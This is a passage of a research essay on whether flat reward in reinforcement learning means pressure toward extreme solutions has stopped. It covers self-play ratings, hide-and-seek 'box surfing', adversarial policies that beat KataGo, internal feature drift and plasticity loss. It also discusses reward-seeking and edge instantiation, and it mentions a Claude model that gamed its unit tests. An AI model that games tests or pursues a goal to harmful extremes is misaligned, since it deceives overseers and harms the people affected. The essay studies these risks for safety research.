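The last column converts the win rates to *Elo*, the rating scale used in chess. Elo is the logistic model above in other units. A player who wins with probability $p$ has a rating advantage of

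$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so a win rate of 64% corresponds to 100 points and one of 91% to 400.

Gaps this small are hard to measure. If each win rate were measured over 1,000 games, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 Elo points, and none of the three rates would differ from 50% by two standard errors. A difference that large would require about 1,900 games for a true rate of 52.3% and about 12,000 for one of 50.9%. The apparent slowdown from 16 Elo points to 6 could easily be noise.

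Adding up the gaps gives only a rough estimate of the total improvement. At an average of 11 points, the 24 intervals of 16 steps between the start and step 384 would total about 270 points, enough to beat the untrained model in 83% of games. But the table includes only three of those intervals, and the sum assumes that if one checkpoint beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. A match between the last checkpoint and the first would avoid both problems.

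Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, which they interpret as exploitation of a static opponent, while they take the steady 50–52% in self-play as confirmation of continued learning. The win rates can't support these interpretations, because a policy that had stopped learning would also score 50% against its earlier copy, and a model that was simply getting better at the games would also win more often against a fixed opponent. The better evidence is that the models trained against fixed opponents gained less on the benchmarks.

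A 4-billion-parameter base model improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on average over eight benchmarks, but a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions improved only from 23.9 to 25.9. As in the one-example experiments, part of the base model's gain could come from practice with a strict answer format rather than from better strategy.

The average reward would also stay flat during a collapse, because the two players' rewards add up to zero in every game. Liu, Yu and colleagues normally subtract a separate baseline for each game and role, because moving first or seeing different cards gives one side an advantage. When they left out these baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%.

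When the two roles differ, each side's reward can change, but it remains a poor measure of skill. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had one model write questions that require a web search and then answer them. The solver earned a reward for each correct answer, and the question writer earned more when the solver failed more often. To keep the writer from winning with impossible questions, they discarded any question that the solver could not answer even when given the writer's search results.

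When only the solver learned, its reward quickly leveled off near 0.9, and its accuracy on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell. When both roles learned, the solver's reward rose and then dipped slightly, while held-out accuracy kept improving. This run's average over seven benchmarks ended at 49.5, compared with 44.2 for the solver-only run and 41.5 before training. Lu and colleagues call the dip evidence that the questions got harder. The held-out scores support that interpretation, but the dip alone does not, because a worsening solver would produce the same dip.

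### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of a late change in self-play comes from OpenAI, where Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders earned 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

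After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

At that point, roughly 110 million games in, the researchers thought they had seen the last stage. After 380 million games, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent move while standing on a box it is holding. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

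The stretch of training that led up to box surfing was more than twice as long as all the training before that stretch. The strategy is a fair example of edge instantiation because it satisfies the stated goal through a quirk of the physics that nobody intended as part of the game.

The hide-and-seek experiment shows how much behavior can change after it seems to have settled, but its reward curves weren't flat. Hiders and seekers have different tasks, so each team's average reward rose and fell during training. The reward also didn't closely track the discoveries. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to stop box surfing, probably because small teams lacked the time to lock every box.

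It also shows why a claim that optimization pressure is exhausted in a game has to specify the opponents. Carrying a box to the edge of the play area gains the seekers nothing until the hiders start leaving ramps there, so the seekers could have had almost nothing left to learn against one generation of hiders and a great deal to learn against the next. A period without new strategies may also just reflect the training settings, since runs with batch sizes of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached ramp defense, while the standard batch size of 64,000 did.

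### Change in circles

A policy can also keep changing and beating its recent copies without getting better overall. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) studied this in simulated robots that evolve as predators and prey. They call improvement against current opponents *local progress*, improvement against earlier opponents *historical progress*, and improvement against all possible opponents *global progress*.

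In their example of a cycle, the first population uses strategy A, which beats the second population's strategy B. The second population switches to C, which beats A. The first then switches to D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the second population goes back to B, and the first returns to A. Each switch improves a population's results against its opponent's current strategy, but after four switches both populations are using their original strategies again.

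Balduzzi and colleagues give a very clean mathematical case, the *disc game*. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the payoff is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1 .$$

At $w = v$ the learner's gradient is $(v_2, -v_1)$, which is perpendicular to $v$ and has the same length. Under gradient flow, the policy therefore circles the center at constant speed and returns to its starting point after each full turn. If it is at distance $r$ from the center and has turned through an angle $\alpha$ since an earlier version, its payoff against that version is $r^2 \sin\alpha$. It beats every version from the last half turn and loses to those from the half turn before that.

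The disc game's training curves look the same as those of the game with ever-growing skill. In both, the payoff against the current copy is zero, the gradient never vanishes, and each version beats the one just before it. Adding up the Elo gaps between neighboring versions would give a rating that rises forever, although no agent in the disc game is better than any other on average. Matches against much older versions are needed to distinguish the two games.

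Most real games lie in between. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this kind splits into a *transitive* part, in which a single rating determines who beats whom, and a *cyclic* part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population. *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that gradient-based methods often stagnate in the cyclic part.

Training against an archive of old opponents prevents the simplest cycles, but agents may improve only against those past opponents (historical progress). Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which robots that faced every archived champion got steadily better against the archive but developed less effective strategies than robots evolved without it. They attribute this partly to early convergence, and the archive also contained too few kinds of opponent.

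### Ratings that level off

Because the score against the current copy is uninformative, researchers often rate saved checkpoints by playing them against each other. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) used this method for two simulated humanoid robots that play tag. One policy learned both roles by playing against a pool of up to 32 of its earlier checkpoints. On a scale where the untrained policy is at 0, the Elo rating rose sharply for about 5,000 iterations and then stayed near 1200 for the rest of the roughly 40,000-iteration run.

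Behavior kept changing during the plateau. Around iteration 19,000 the pursuer began to win more often against earlier evaders, and between 39,000 and 43,000 the evader improved against earlier pursuers. Hogg and colleagues conclude that the two roles were trading advantages and had not settled into fixed behavior.

A flat Elo curve is stronger evidence of stagnation than a flat self-play reward, because the ratings come from games against older checkpoints. If later versions had beaten all the earlier ones more and more often, the curve would have kept rising. But a single rating cannot represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo, as three identical players would. The tag results fit a cycle, a tradeoff between the roles, or drift among equally good policies.

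The experiment used only one seed, and each checkpoint's 4,096 games are split among all its predecessors. With 20 predecessors, each pair plays about 205 games, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so only large shifts in individual match-ups are reliable. The robots also moved strangely in many games. Hogg and colleagues suspect that some of these motions exploit the simulator's handling of contact, but they haven't yet separated exploits from poor play.

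*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) found that a plateau like this can depend on the choice of opponents. Ding trained a badminton-playing policy mainly against its most recent checkpoints, and its Elo leveled off after about 3 million steps. One branch then continued as before, while another drew most of its opponents from the whole history of the run. The second branch kept improving until it leveled off at 5 to 6 million steps. Ding ran both branches with five seeds, and the average difference was clear, although individual runs varied.

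So the first plateau did not mean that the policy had reached its limit. It is less certain that the second branch made global progress, because the opponents used to rate it were also checkpoints from across the training history, much like those it had practiced against. Ding's table of match-ups also has exceptions where a later policy does worse against an older style, but with 200 rallies per match-up, each win rate is uncertain by about seven points either way.

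### Strong players with a large weakness

Ratings depend on which opponents take part. *Exploitability* avoids this by considering the worst possible opponent. It is the payoff that a best response, the strategy that does best against a given policy, achieves above the value of the game. In a symmetric zero-sum game that value is zero, so

$$\text{exploitability}(v) = \max_{w}\, \phi(w,v).$$

If a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the player's exploitability is therefore 0.1. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero. In the disc game with a disc of radius 1, an agent's exploitability equals its distance from the center. Self-play with infinitely small steps leaves that distance unchanged, and larger steps increase it. With a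 learning rate of 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps, unless the policy reaches the edge first, even though each new version beats the last.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, but any opponent that wins more than half its games provides a lower bound. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such opponents for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary only to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

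The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Measured as the adversary's win probability minus one half, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo then fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. More calculation during the game helps only partly, since the adversary still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

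The same adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. No single Elo rating fits both results, because a 97% win rate against KataGo would place the adversary about 600 points above it, while the losses would place the adversary below people far weaker than KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues mention an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make cycles mainly a problem for beginners. The adversary's results are strong evidence against relying on that argument.

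The obvious defense is to train KataGo on the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses and trained new adversaries against each. "Visits" are the positions the defending program examines per move, and about 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defense | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
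| Self-play from hand-written ring positions, December 2023 network | Tricks the program into giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same defense, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
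| Different network architecture (a vision transformer) | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did help. A 4% win rate for the attacker is close to a successful defense against that particular attack, and a 42% win rate gives no lower bound on exploitability, because the attacker loses more often than it wins. But 42% is still high for an opponent that wins by tricks rather than good play. Most of these attackers also needed little computation. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat.

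In each round of the nine-round defense, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender until its win rate against the latest adversary leveled off, typically above 95%. Each plateau showed that the defender had little left to learn against that adversary, but not that it had learned the general lesson about rings, which human beginners pick up easily.

The adversaries' plateaus were misleading too. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather poorly, which made the defenders from those rounds look robust. The ninth adversary, which trained longer, beat all of those defenders. A new adversary's failure to find a weakness is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists.

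The transformer shared the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues rule out the original network architecture as the cause and name self-play as a likely one. A policy that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself probably almost never sees a ring of this kind. After KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the training games from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent, the program learned to defend well against the original adversary. The policy was therefore capable of learning more, but ordinary self-play put almost no pressure on it to do so.

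Two events from the summer of 2026 illustrate that a Go program can be very strong and still be exploitable. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강성전, 2026) reports that the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July. But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat top programs by playing deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke's claim is not a measured result, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues had already found that human experts could copy the ring attack and win consistently without a computer's help.

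## Internal features and trainability during a plateau

Reward, accuracy, response length and win rate describe a policy's behavior. Two policies can match on all of these and still differ inside the network, and that difference can matter once training continues.

### Measuring change inside a network

The simplest measurement is the distance between the weights of two checkpoints, $\|\theta_t - \theta_0\|$. It shows that the weights changed but not what effect the change had. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter code model through pretraining, where the model learns only to predict text and there is no reward. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps late in training, the weights of one layer moved 30% as far as independent steps of the same size would have carried them, compared with 65% early on, because successive steps increasingly canceled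 each other.

RLVR seems to follow a much straighter path. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the change across checkpoints was strongly linear for many models and algorithms, and models extrapolated from early steps scored nearly as well as models trained for longer. Similar scores would mean little on a plateau, where almost any nearby checkpoint scores about the same.

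Another method compares *activations*, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes an input. Researchers feed the same text to both checkpoints and measure how similar the activations are, or train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the activations to see whether some piece of information can still be read from them.

Activations are hard to interpret one unit at a time, because a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features:

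$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$. Each feature has a strength in $z$ and a direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text on which it is strongest. Feature numbering is arbitrary, so feature 500 in an SAE trained on one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 500 in an SAE trained on another.

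### Mostly formatting, and mostly early

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) got around this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training one SAE on activations pooled from the untrained model and all its RL checkpoints, then freezing it. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on mathematics problems for 600 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50. A response earned the reward only if it had the right number inside an answer tag or a box. The SAE had 12,288 features, with at most 32 active at a time, and took its input from layer 27 of 28 at the last token of the prompt.

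About ten features accounted for much of the change. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so training mostly affected layers close to the output.

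About 86% of the total amplification happened before step 50, mostly in features related to format. Features related to reasoning content changed later. Step 50 was the first checkpoint after the start, so the amplification may have taken all 50 steps or only five. Du and colleagues call the change gradual, which fits poorly with so much of it happening in the first of twelve intervals.

Four training algorithms changed the features in partly similar ways. The feature changes had an average rank correlation of 0.42 between algorithms, and every pair correlated positively. Pure drift would give correlations near zero, so something pushed these runs in a shared direction.

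However, the dictionary left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained before training and 54% after, and it cannot detect changes in that part. When the researchers trained other kinds of SAE on the same activations, the directions of the most amplified features had a similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. This is clearly above chance, but the lists of most amplified features still differed substantially.

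### A plateau caused by the learning rate

Reward leveled off early in this run, which Du and colleagues attribute to the learning-rate schedule. They used cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. If the rate reaches zero at the end of the run, the last fifth of the run contains only 1.3% of the summed learning rate, so the policy can hardly change during that time, however large the reward gradient is.

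The learning-rate schedule can't explain why the features changed so early. The first 50 of 600 steps account for about 17% of the summed learning rate but 86% of the amplification. Per unit of learning rate, the features changed about 30 times faster in those steps than afterward.

To test their explanation, the researchers restarted from the plateau checkpoint and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. In the table, strict accuracy requires the right answer in the required wrapper, lenient accuracy ignores the format, and the last column counts responses with a valid wrapper. The steered model is explained below.

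| Model | Strict | Lenient | Valid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| End of the short run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| After the restart | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Strict accuracy more than doubled after a plateau that looked like the end of learning. The paper describes the restart as raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% and the wrapper rate from 10.8% to 98.3%. Those starting values are apparently from the untrained model, since the short run had already raised the wrapper rate to 53.3%. Comparing the last two rows of the table therefore gives a better estimate of the restart's effect, if the restart began where the short run ended.

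Much of the gain in strict accuracy still came from better formatting. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the wrapper rate, so a better wrapper rate alone would have raised strict accuracy to about 30%. The other ten points required more correct answers. The published confidence intervals imply 120 test problems, so the lenient gain was 12 problems, or about 1.6 standard errors. The results are therefore strong evidence that the plateau was not a limit, but only suggestive evidence of better reasoning.

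Wilam found a plateau that may have depended on the learning rate in the opposite way. Near the end of pretraining, a branch of the run lowered the learning rate, and the loss in 7 of 23 measured series ended clearly below the floor it had reached at the constant rate. A high rate can keep a model bouncing around a minimum that smaller steps would reach. But the training data changed at the same time, so the lower learning rate may not have caused the improvement.

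### Do internal changes matter if behavior stays the same?

Many different weight settings produce exactly the same behavior. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's output. Someone could therefore object that internal changes during a plateau are irrelevant.

The objection is partly right. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) showed with theory and simulations that noisy updates keep changing a network's representations after training is complete, with no measurable change in performance. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzed deep linear networks and found that hidden representations can vary freely while the network's function stays the same. But a linear decoder trained on the original representation quickly got worse as the network moved among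 equivalent solutions. A monitoring tool fitted to an early checkpoint could fail in the same way, even if the model's behavior hadn't changed.

Wilam tested this kind of drift on 169 pieces of Python syntax, such as the *for* loop. For each one, he identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly. For the 16 pieces whose grammar fixes what comes next, the prediction loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training. The set of strongest-responding neurons kept changing until the end of training for all 169 pieces, and only 14% of the neurons identified at the 4% mark were still in the set at the last checkpoint.

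Wilam then removed neurons to see which ones the model depended on. At the end of training, removing the current set raised the loss by 0.40 nats (the unit of the loss) more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the old set raised it by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, which was not a reliable difference. The drift therefore did not affect the output, but it changed which neurons produced that output. Wilam also concludes that the model relied increasingly on its current neurons while the loss was flat. The extra loss from removing them rose from 0.25 to 0.40 nats, but the uncertainty intervals (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70) overlap almost completely.

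The closest parallel in reinforcement learning is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which used REINFORCE to train a small network to steer a mouse to cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. The policy first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight for the cheese wherever it was. Performance was flat for long stretches between these stages.

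They tracked the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of how complex a solution is. Roughly, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the current solution's shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. A low coefficient means the parameters can vary a lot without hurting performance. The coefficient averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. Within the last stage it gradually fell in every run, while the policy and its reward barely changed.

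Elliott and colleagues interpret the coefficient's fall as a move toward simpler representations of the same policy. This movement can happen without any remaining reward pressure, because they used REINFORCE without a baseline, which keeps moving the parameters even when all rewards are equal. The coefficient also jumped when performance did, so it gave no obvious warning that a plateau was about to end.

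The objection fails when training continues, because two networks with identical behavior can respond differently to the same update. Take a network that multiplies its input by $u = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are its only weights. Under gradient flow on a loss $L(u)$, with an input of 1,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -(a^2 + b^2)\,L'(u).$$

The weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give $u = 6$, so no behavioral test can distinguish the two networks. But $a^2 + b^2$ is 13 for the first and about 400 for the second, so the second starts learning a new target about 31 times faster.

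### Trainability

A policy's *trainability* is how well it can learn from further training. Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on one task and then on another. The tasks were competition mathematics, evaluated on AIME problems, and AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls apps. They compared GRPO, DAPO and their own REPO-R, which gives extra weight to rare correct tokens and adjusts that weight to hold entropy near its starting value.

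After the mathematics stage, the three policies looked almost equally good. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Algorithm | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45% | 32% | −47% |
| DAPO | 43% | 32% | +158% |
| REPO-R | 45% | 34% | +91% |

When training continued on AppWorld, the GRPO policy did significantly worse than the other two. Petrenko and colleagues show this second stage only as curves, again averaged over three seeds. They argue that the GRPO policy had too little entropy left to explore and discover how the new task works. The same pattern appeared when AppWorld came first, but in that order the policies already differed after the first stage (46% for GRPO, 51% for DAPO and 49% for REPO-R on the normal test set).

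The GRPO policy may have done badly on AppWorld partly because GRPO learns the task less well than the other algorithms. GRPO trailed them even when it started from the original model, and each run appears to have kept its algorithm in the second stage. Training all three mathematics policies on AppWorld with the same algorithm would isolate the effect of the starting policy. The mathematics scores also peaked very early, so these checkpoints had not spent long on a plateau.

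Trainability can also suffer before reinforcement learning begins. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) studied models that had trained for too long on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). During the reinforcement learning that followed, gradients were large, but the parameters made little effective movement and the models did not improve meaningfully. A large gradient therefore does not guarantee that a policy can still improve. The paper proposes repairing such models by blending their weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons responsible for abnormal outputs.

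### Representation collapse in long PPO runs

Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn *loss of plasticity*. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied this loss in PPO agents that played six Atari games or controlled simulated bodies in four movement tasks. They ran five seeds per setting, kept the learning rate constant, and measured several properties of the policy network's last hidden layer.

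One was the *feature rank*, the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the layer's activations:

$$\min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{j \le k} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j^2} > 0.99\Big\}.$$

The $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the activations, in decreasing order, and $\sigma_j^2$ measures how much of the variation lies along direction $j$. A low rank means the network represents different situations in nearly the same way. To test trainability directly, the researchers also measured *capacity loss* by giving each checkpoint a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialized network and recording the remaining error.

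Some of the damage clearly came before performance fell. The magnitude of the layer's pre-activations (its values before the activation function) grew throughout training in every game and task. Feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight movement-task settings (four tasks, each run with two activation functions). Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four tasks, at about the same time as feature rank. Capacity loss worsened during training and rose sharply around the time of the collapse, and the agents did not recover.

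Growth in the inputs was therefore an early sign of collapse but not a specific one, since the inputs also grew in runs that never collapsed within the training budget. Changes in rank were a more specific sign but appeared later. Moalla and colleagues say that the causal link they draw holds mainly near the collapse. Performance was often still rising before these declines, so this was not a case of hidden damage during a reward plateau.

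The collapsed policies had high entropy. Nearly all neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, so the network chose from the same almost uniform distribution of actions in every situation. High entropy was therefore not a sign of trainability in these agents, although the sequential experiment might suggest that it would be.

PPO's clipping did not prevent the collapse, and a small example shows why. Suppose only one neuron is still active, and its output is twice as large in situation Y as in situation X. An action's log-odds are a weight times that output, so an update to the weight that raises them by 0.1 in X raises them by 0.2 in Y. Clipping can stop the updates from Y once the action's probability there has changed too much, but the updates from X continue to push that probability further.

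The best evidence that the internal changes contributed to the collapse comes from an experiment in which the researchers penalized large changes in the layer's inputs between the policy that collected the data and the updated one. Input size and capacity loss fell, rank rose, and performance no longer collapsed in the two games they examined most closely. The penalty also restrains the policy's behavior, so it may have helped in other ways. Changes to the Adam optimizer, such as resetting its running averages, raised the rank in the Atari games but did not prevent collapse.

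These were small networks without normalization layers or weight decay, and language models may behave differently. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), earlier work had left open whether GPT-style models lose plasticity when trained on many tasks in realistic text. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites later research in which plasticity loss accompanied abrupt changes in a model's confidence. Its own RLVR experiments suggest that trained models can solve fewer problems mainly because of interference, in which learning some problems makes others harder to solve.

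### From features to behavior

A feature that changes together with the reward may not affect anything. Researchers can test for an effect by adding the feature to a model that lacks it or removing it from a model that has it.

Du and colleagues created the steered model in the table above by adding the directions of the amplified features to the untrained model's activations. This reproduced the whole strict-accuracy gain of the short run, while random directions had no similar effect. The gain after the restart was much larger, and steering reproduced only about 40% of it. The format features therefore explain the model's learning before the plateau well, but its later learning poorly.

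They also identified a small set of features that seemed important for arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed accuracy by less than a point. The trained model therefore relied on the arithmetic features, but activating them in the untrained model was not enough to match its accuracy. Forcing them to be active recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through training. The trained model kept these features active while it wrote, whereas in the untrained model they faded.

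A model's internal features can change more without the model learning more. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* applied a frozen SAE to models trained on problems of different difficulty. Training on problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 new reasoning-related features, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. It also gave the worst results, averaging 30.9 on five benchmarks, compared with 36.7 for training on all the data.

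The same paper used reasoning features as a training signal. In tied groups, it used feature activity as a substitute reward, and in the other groups, it adjusted the updates with a related weighting. The benchmark average rose from 36.7 to 38.4. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from three problems out of 30 to five. The other four benchmarks rose by half a point on average, so this is weak evidence that the features measure anything useful for further learning.

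All these tests link features to what a model can do now. To test whether features predict later behavior, researchers would have to measure them during a plateau, forecast what further training will change, and then continue the run. Moalla and colleagues came closest. They found measurements that worsened before the collapse, but did not use them to forecast which runs would fail.

Internal measurements can also look normal while behavior becomes extreme. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the policy learned to output only the answer in its tag, so responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while reward stayed high. On held-out problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features remained stable.

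## What would show that pressure toward extreme solutions has stopped

An obvious way to keep a policy from going to extremes is to cap the reward. Suppose a policy fills a large cauldron with $x$ buckets of water and earns

$$r = \frac{\min(x,10)}{10},$$

so anything above ten buckets earns nothing extra. The policy can't control the amount exactly. Let $x$ follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and let training change only $m$. With $\Phi$ as the normal cumulative distribution function, the gradient of expected reward is

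$$\frac{dJ}{dm} = \frac{\Phi(10-m)}{10}.$$

This is a tenth of the probability of ending up below ten buckets, because those are the only outcomes that more water would improve.

| Mean $m$ | Expected reward | Gradient | Time to get there from $m = 10$ under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.960 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.0023 | about 220 |
| 13 | 0.99996 | 0.00013 | about 2,500 |
| 14 | 0.9999993 | 0.000003 | about 80,000 |

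Going from 10 to 12 buckets raises the expected reward by only 0.039, while the gradient shrinks by a factor of 22. The cap removes the incentive for unlimited water but leaves an incentive for a safety margin, and that incentive weakens quickly as the margin grows. Without the cap, the reward would be $x/10$ and the gradient would be 0.1 everywhere. By the time the capped policy reached 14 buckets, the uncapped policy would be at about 8,000.

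The uncapped policy's reward would also rise in a straight line, so nobody would mistake this run for a plateau. If an uncapped reward does go flat, something else is probably constraining the policy, such as a KL penalty, a physical limit or a lack of exploration.

The extra water is harmless here, but a policy might become more reliable in other ways. If training could also change the spread of $x$, the pull toward a smaller spread at $m = 12$ would be 0.0054, more than twice the pull toward a higher mean. Yudkowsky's agent has the same kind of incentive when it builds subagents.

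### Does a true plateau end the search for extremes?

Flat training reward is arguably evidence that pressure toward extreme solutions has stopped. If all the responses a policy produces earn the same reward, the reward gradient is zero and doesn't push the policy toward extreme responses or any others. The policy may still drift, but the reward doesn't steer the drift toward extremes.

If a bounded reward has a maximum of 1 and the expected reward is close to it, at $1-\varepsilon$, no strategy, even an undiscovered one, can raise the expected reward by more than $\varepsilon$. The variance of the reward is also at most $\varepsilon$, so the bound that Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved limits the gradient to a constant times $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. This limit falls slowly and is still a tenth of the constant at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

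But $\varepsilon$ limits the gain in reward, not the change in behavior. In the cauldron story, the subagents bring a gain of only 0.0009. GRPO's normalization can also turn small differences in reward into large advantages, as the earlier arithmetic on rare failures showed. If seven of eight rollouts fill the cauldron and the eighth stops at 9.99 buckets, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had left the cauldron empty.

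The guarantee also applies only to the prompts, opponents and environment that produced the plateau. A policy with an expected reward of 0.999 on one set of problems may get 0.6 on the next, where it has much more reward to gain. The guarantee is weak when reward levels off below its maximum. A plateau at 0.6 leaves room for a strategy that earns another 0.4, and the hide-and-seek agents found box surfing only after hundreds of millions of games.

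I find the reassuring argument fairly convincing when the reward is bounded, nearly every rollout earns the maximum, and the conditions stay fixed. The remaining pressure is then mostly slow pressure against rare failures. I don't think the argument is very reassuring when the reward levels off below its maximum.

### What the policy itself may be optimizing

Even after training pressure has stopped, a policy may do some optimization of its own when someone uses it, for example by planning or by trying several approaches.

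Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument for distinguishing reward from what a trained system optimizes for. Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such systems, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In a robot rewarded for putting away trash, those computations are mostly about trash. Selecting policies for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training favors reaching red objects as much as earning reward. A later note limits the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

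On an exhausted plateau, a policy that tries to do the task and one that does whatever it expects to earn reward get the same reward on the training problems, so the reward gradient can't favor either. People often argue that training should gradually favor the second policy, because reward and task completion rarely match perfectly and it will therefore score higher. This argument is reasonable while the two policies still earn different rewards.

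Suppose one policy trained on the capped reward plans to get at least ten buckets with a margin, and another plans to get as much water as possible but can carry only 14 buckets. Both earn almost exactly 1. If someone later gives them a fire hose, the first stops at a full cauldron and the second floods the room. If exceeding the cap never lowers the reward, training doesn't push the policy to adopt the cap as part of its goal.

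Olli Järviniemi, in a review published with Turner's essay, agrees that it takes an argument to show that a trained policy will pursue reward. But Järviniemi later added that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, citing a Claude model that gamed its unit tests. A policy can game a test without pursuing reward. Edge instantiation doesn't require pursuing reward either, since a policy that pursues only water can still flood the room.

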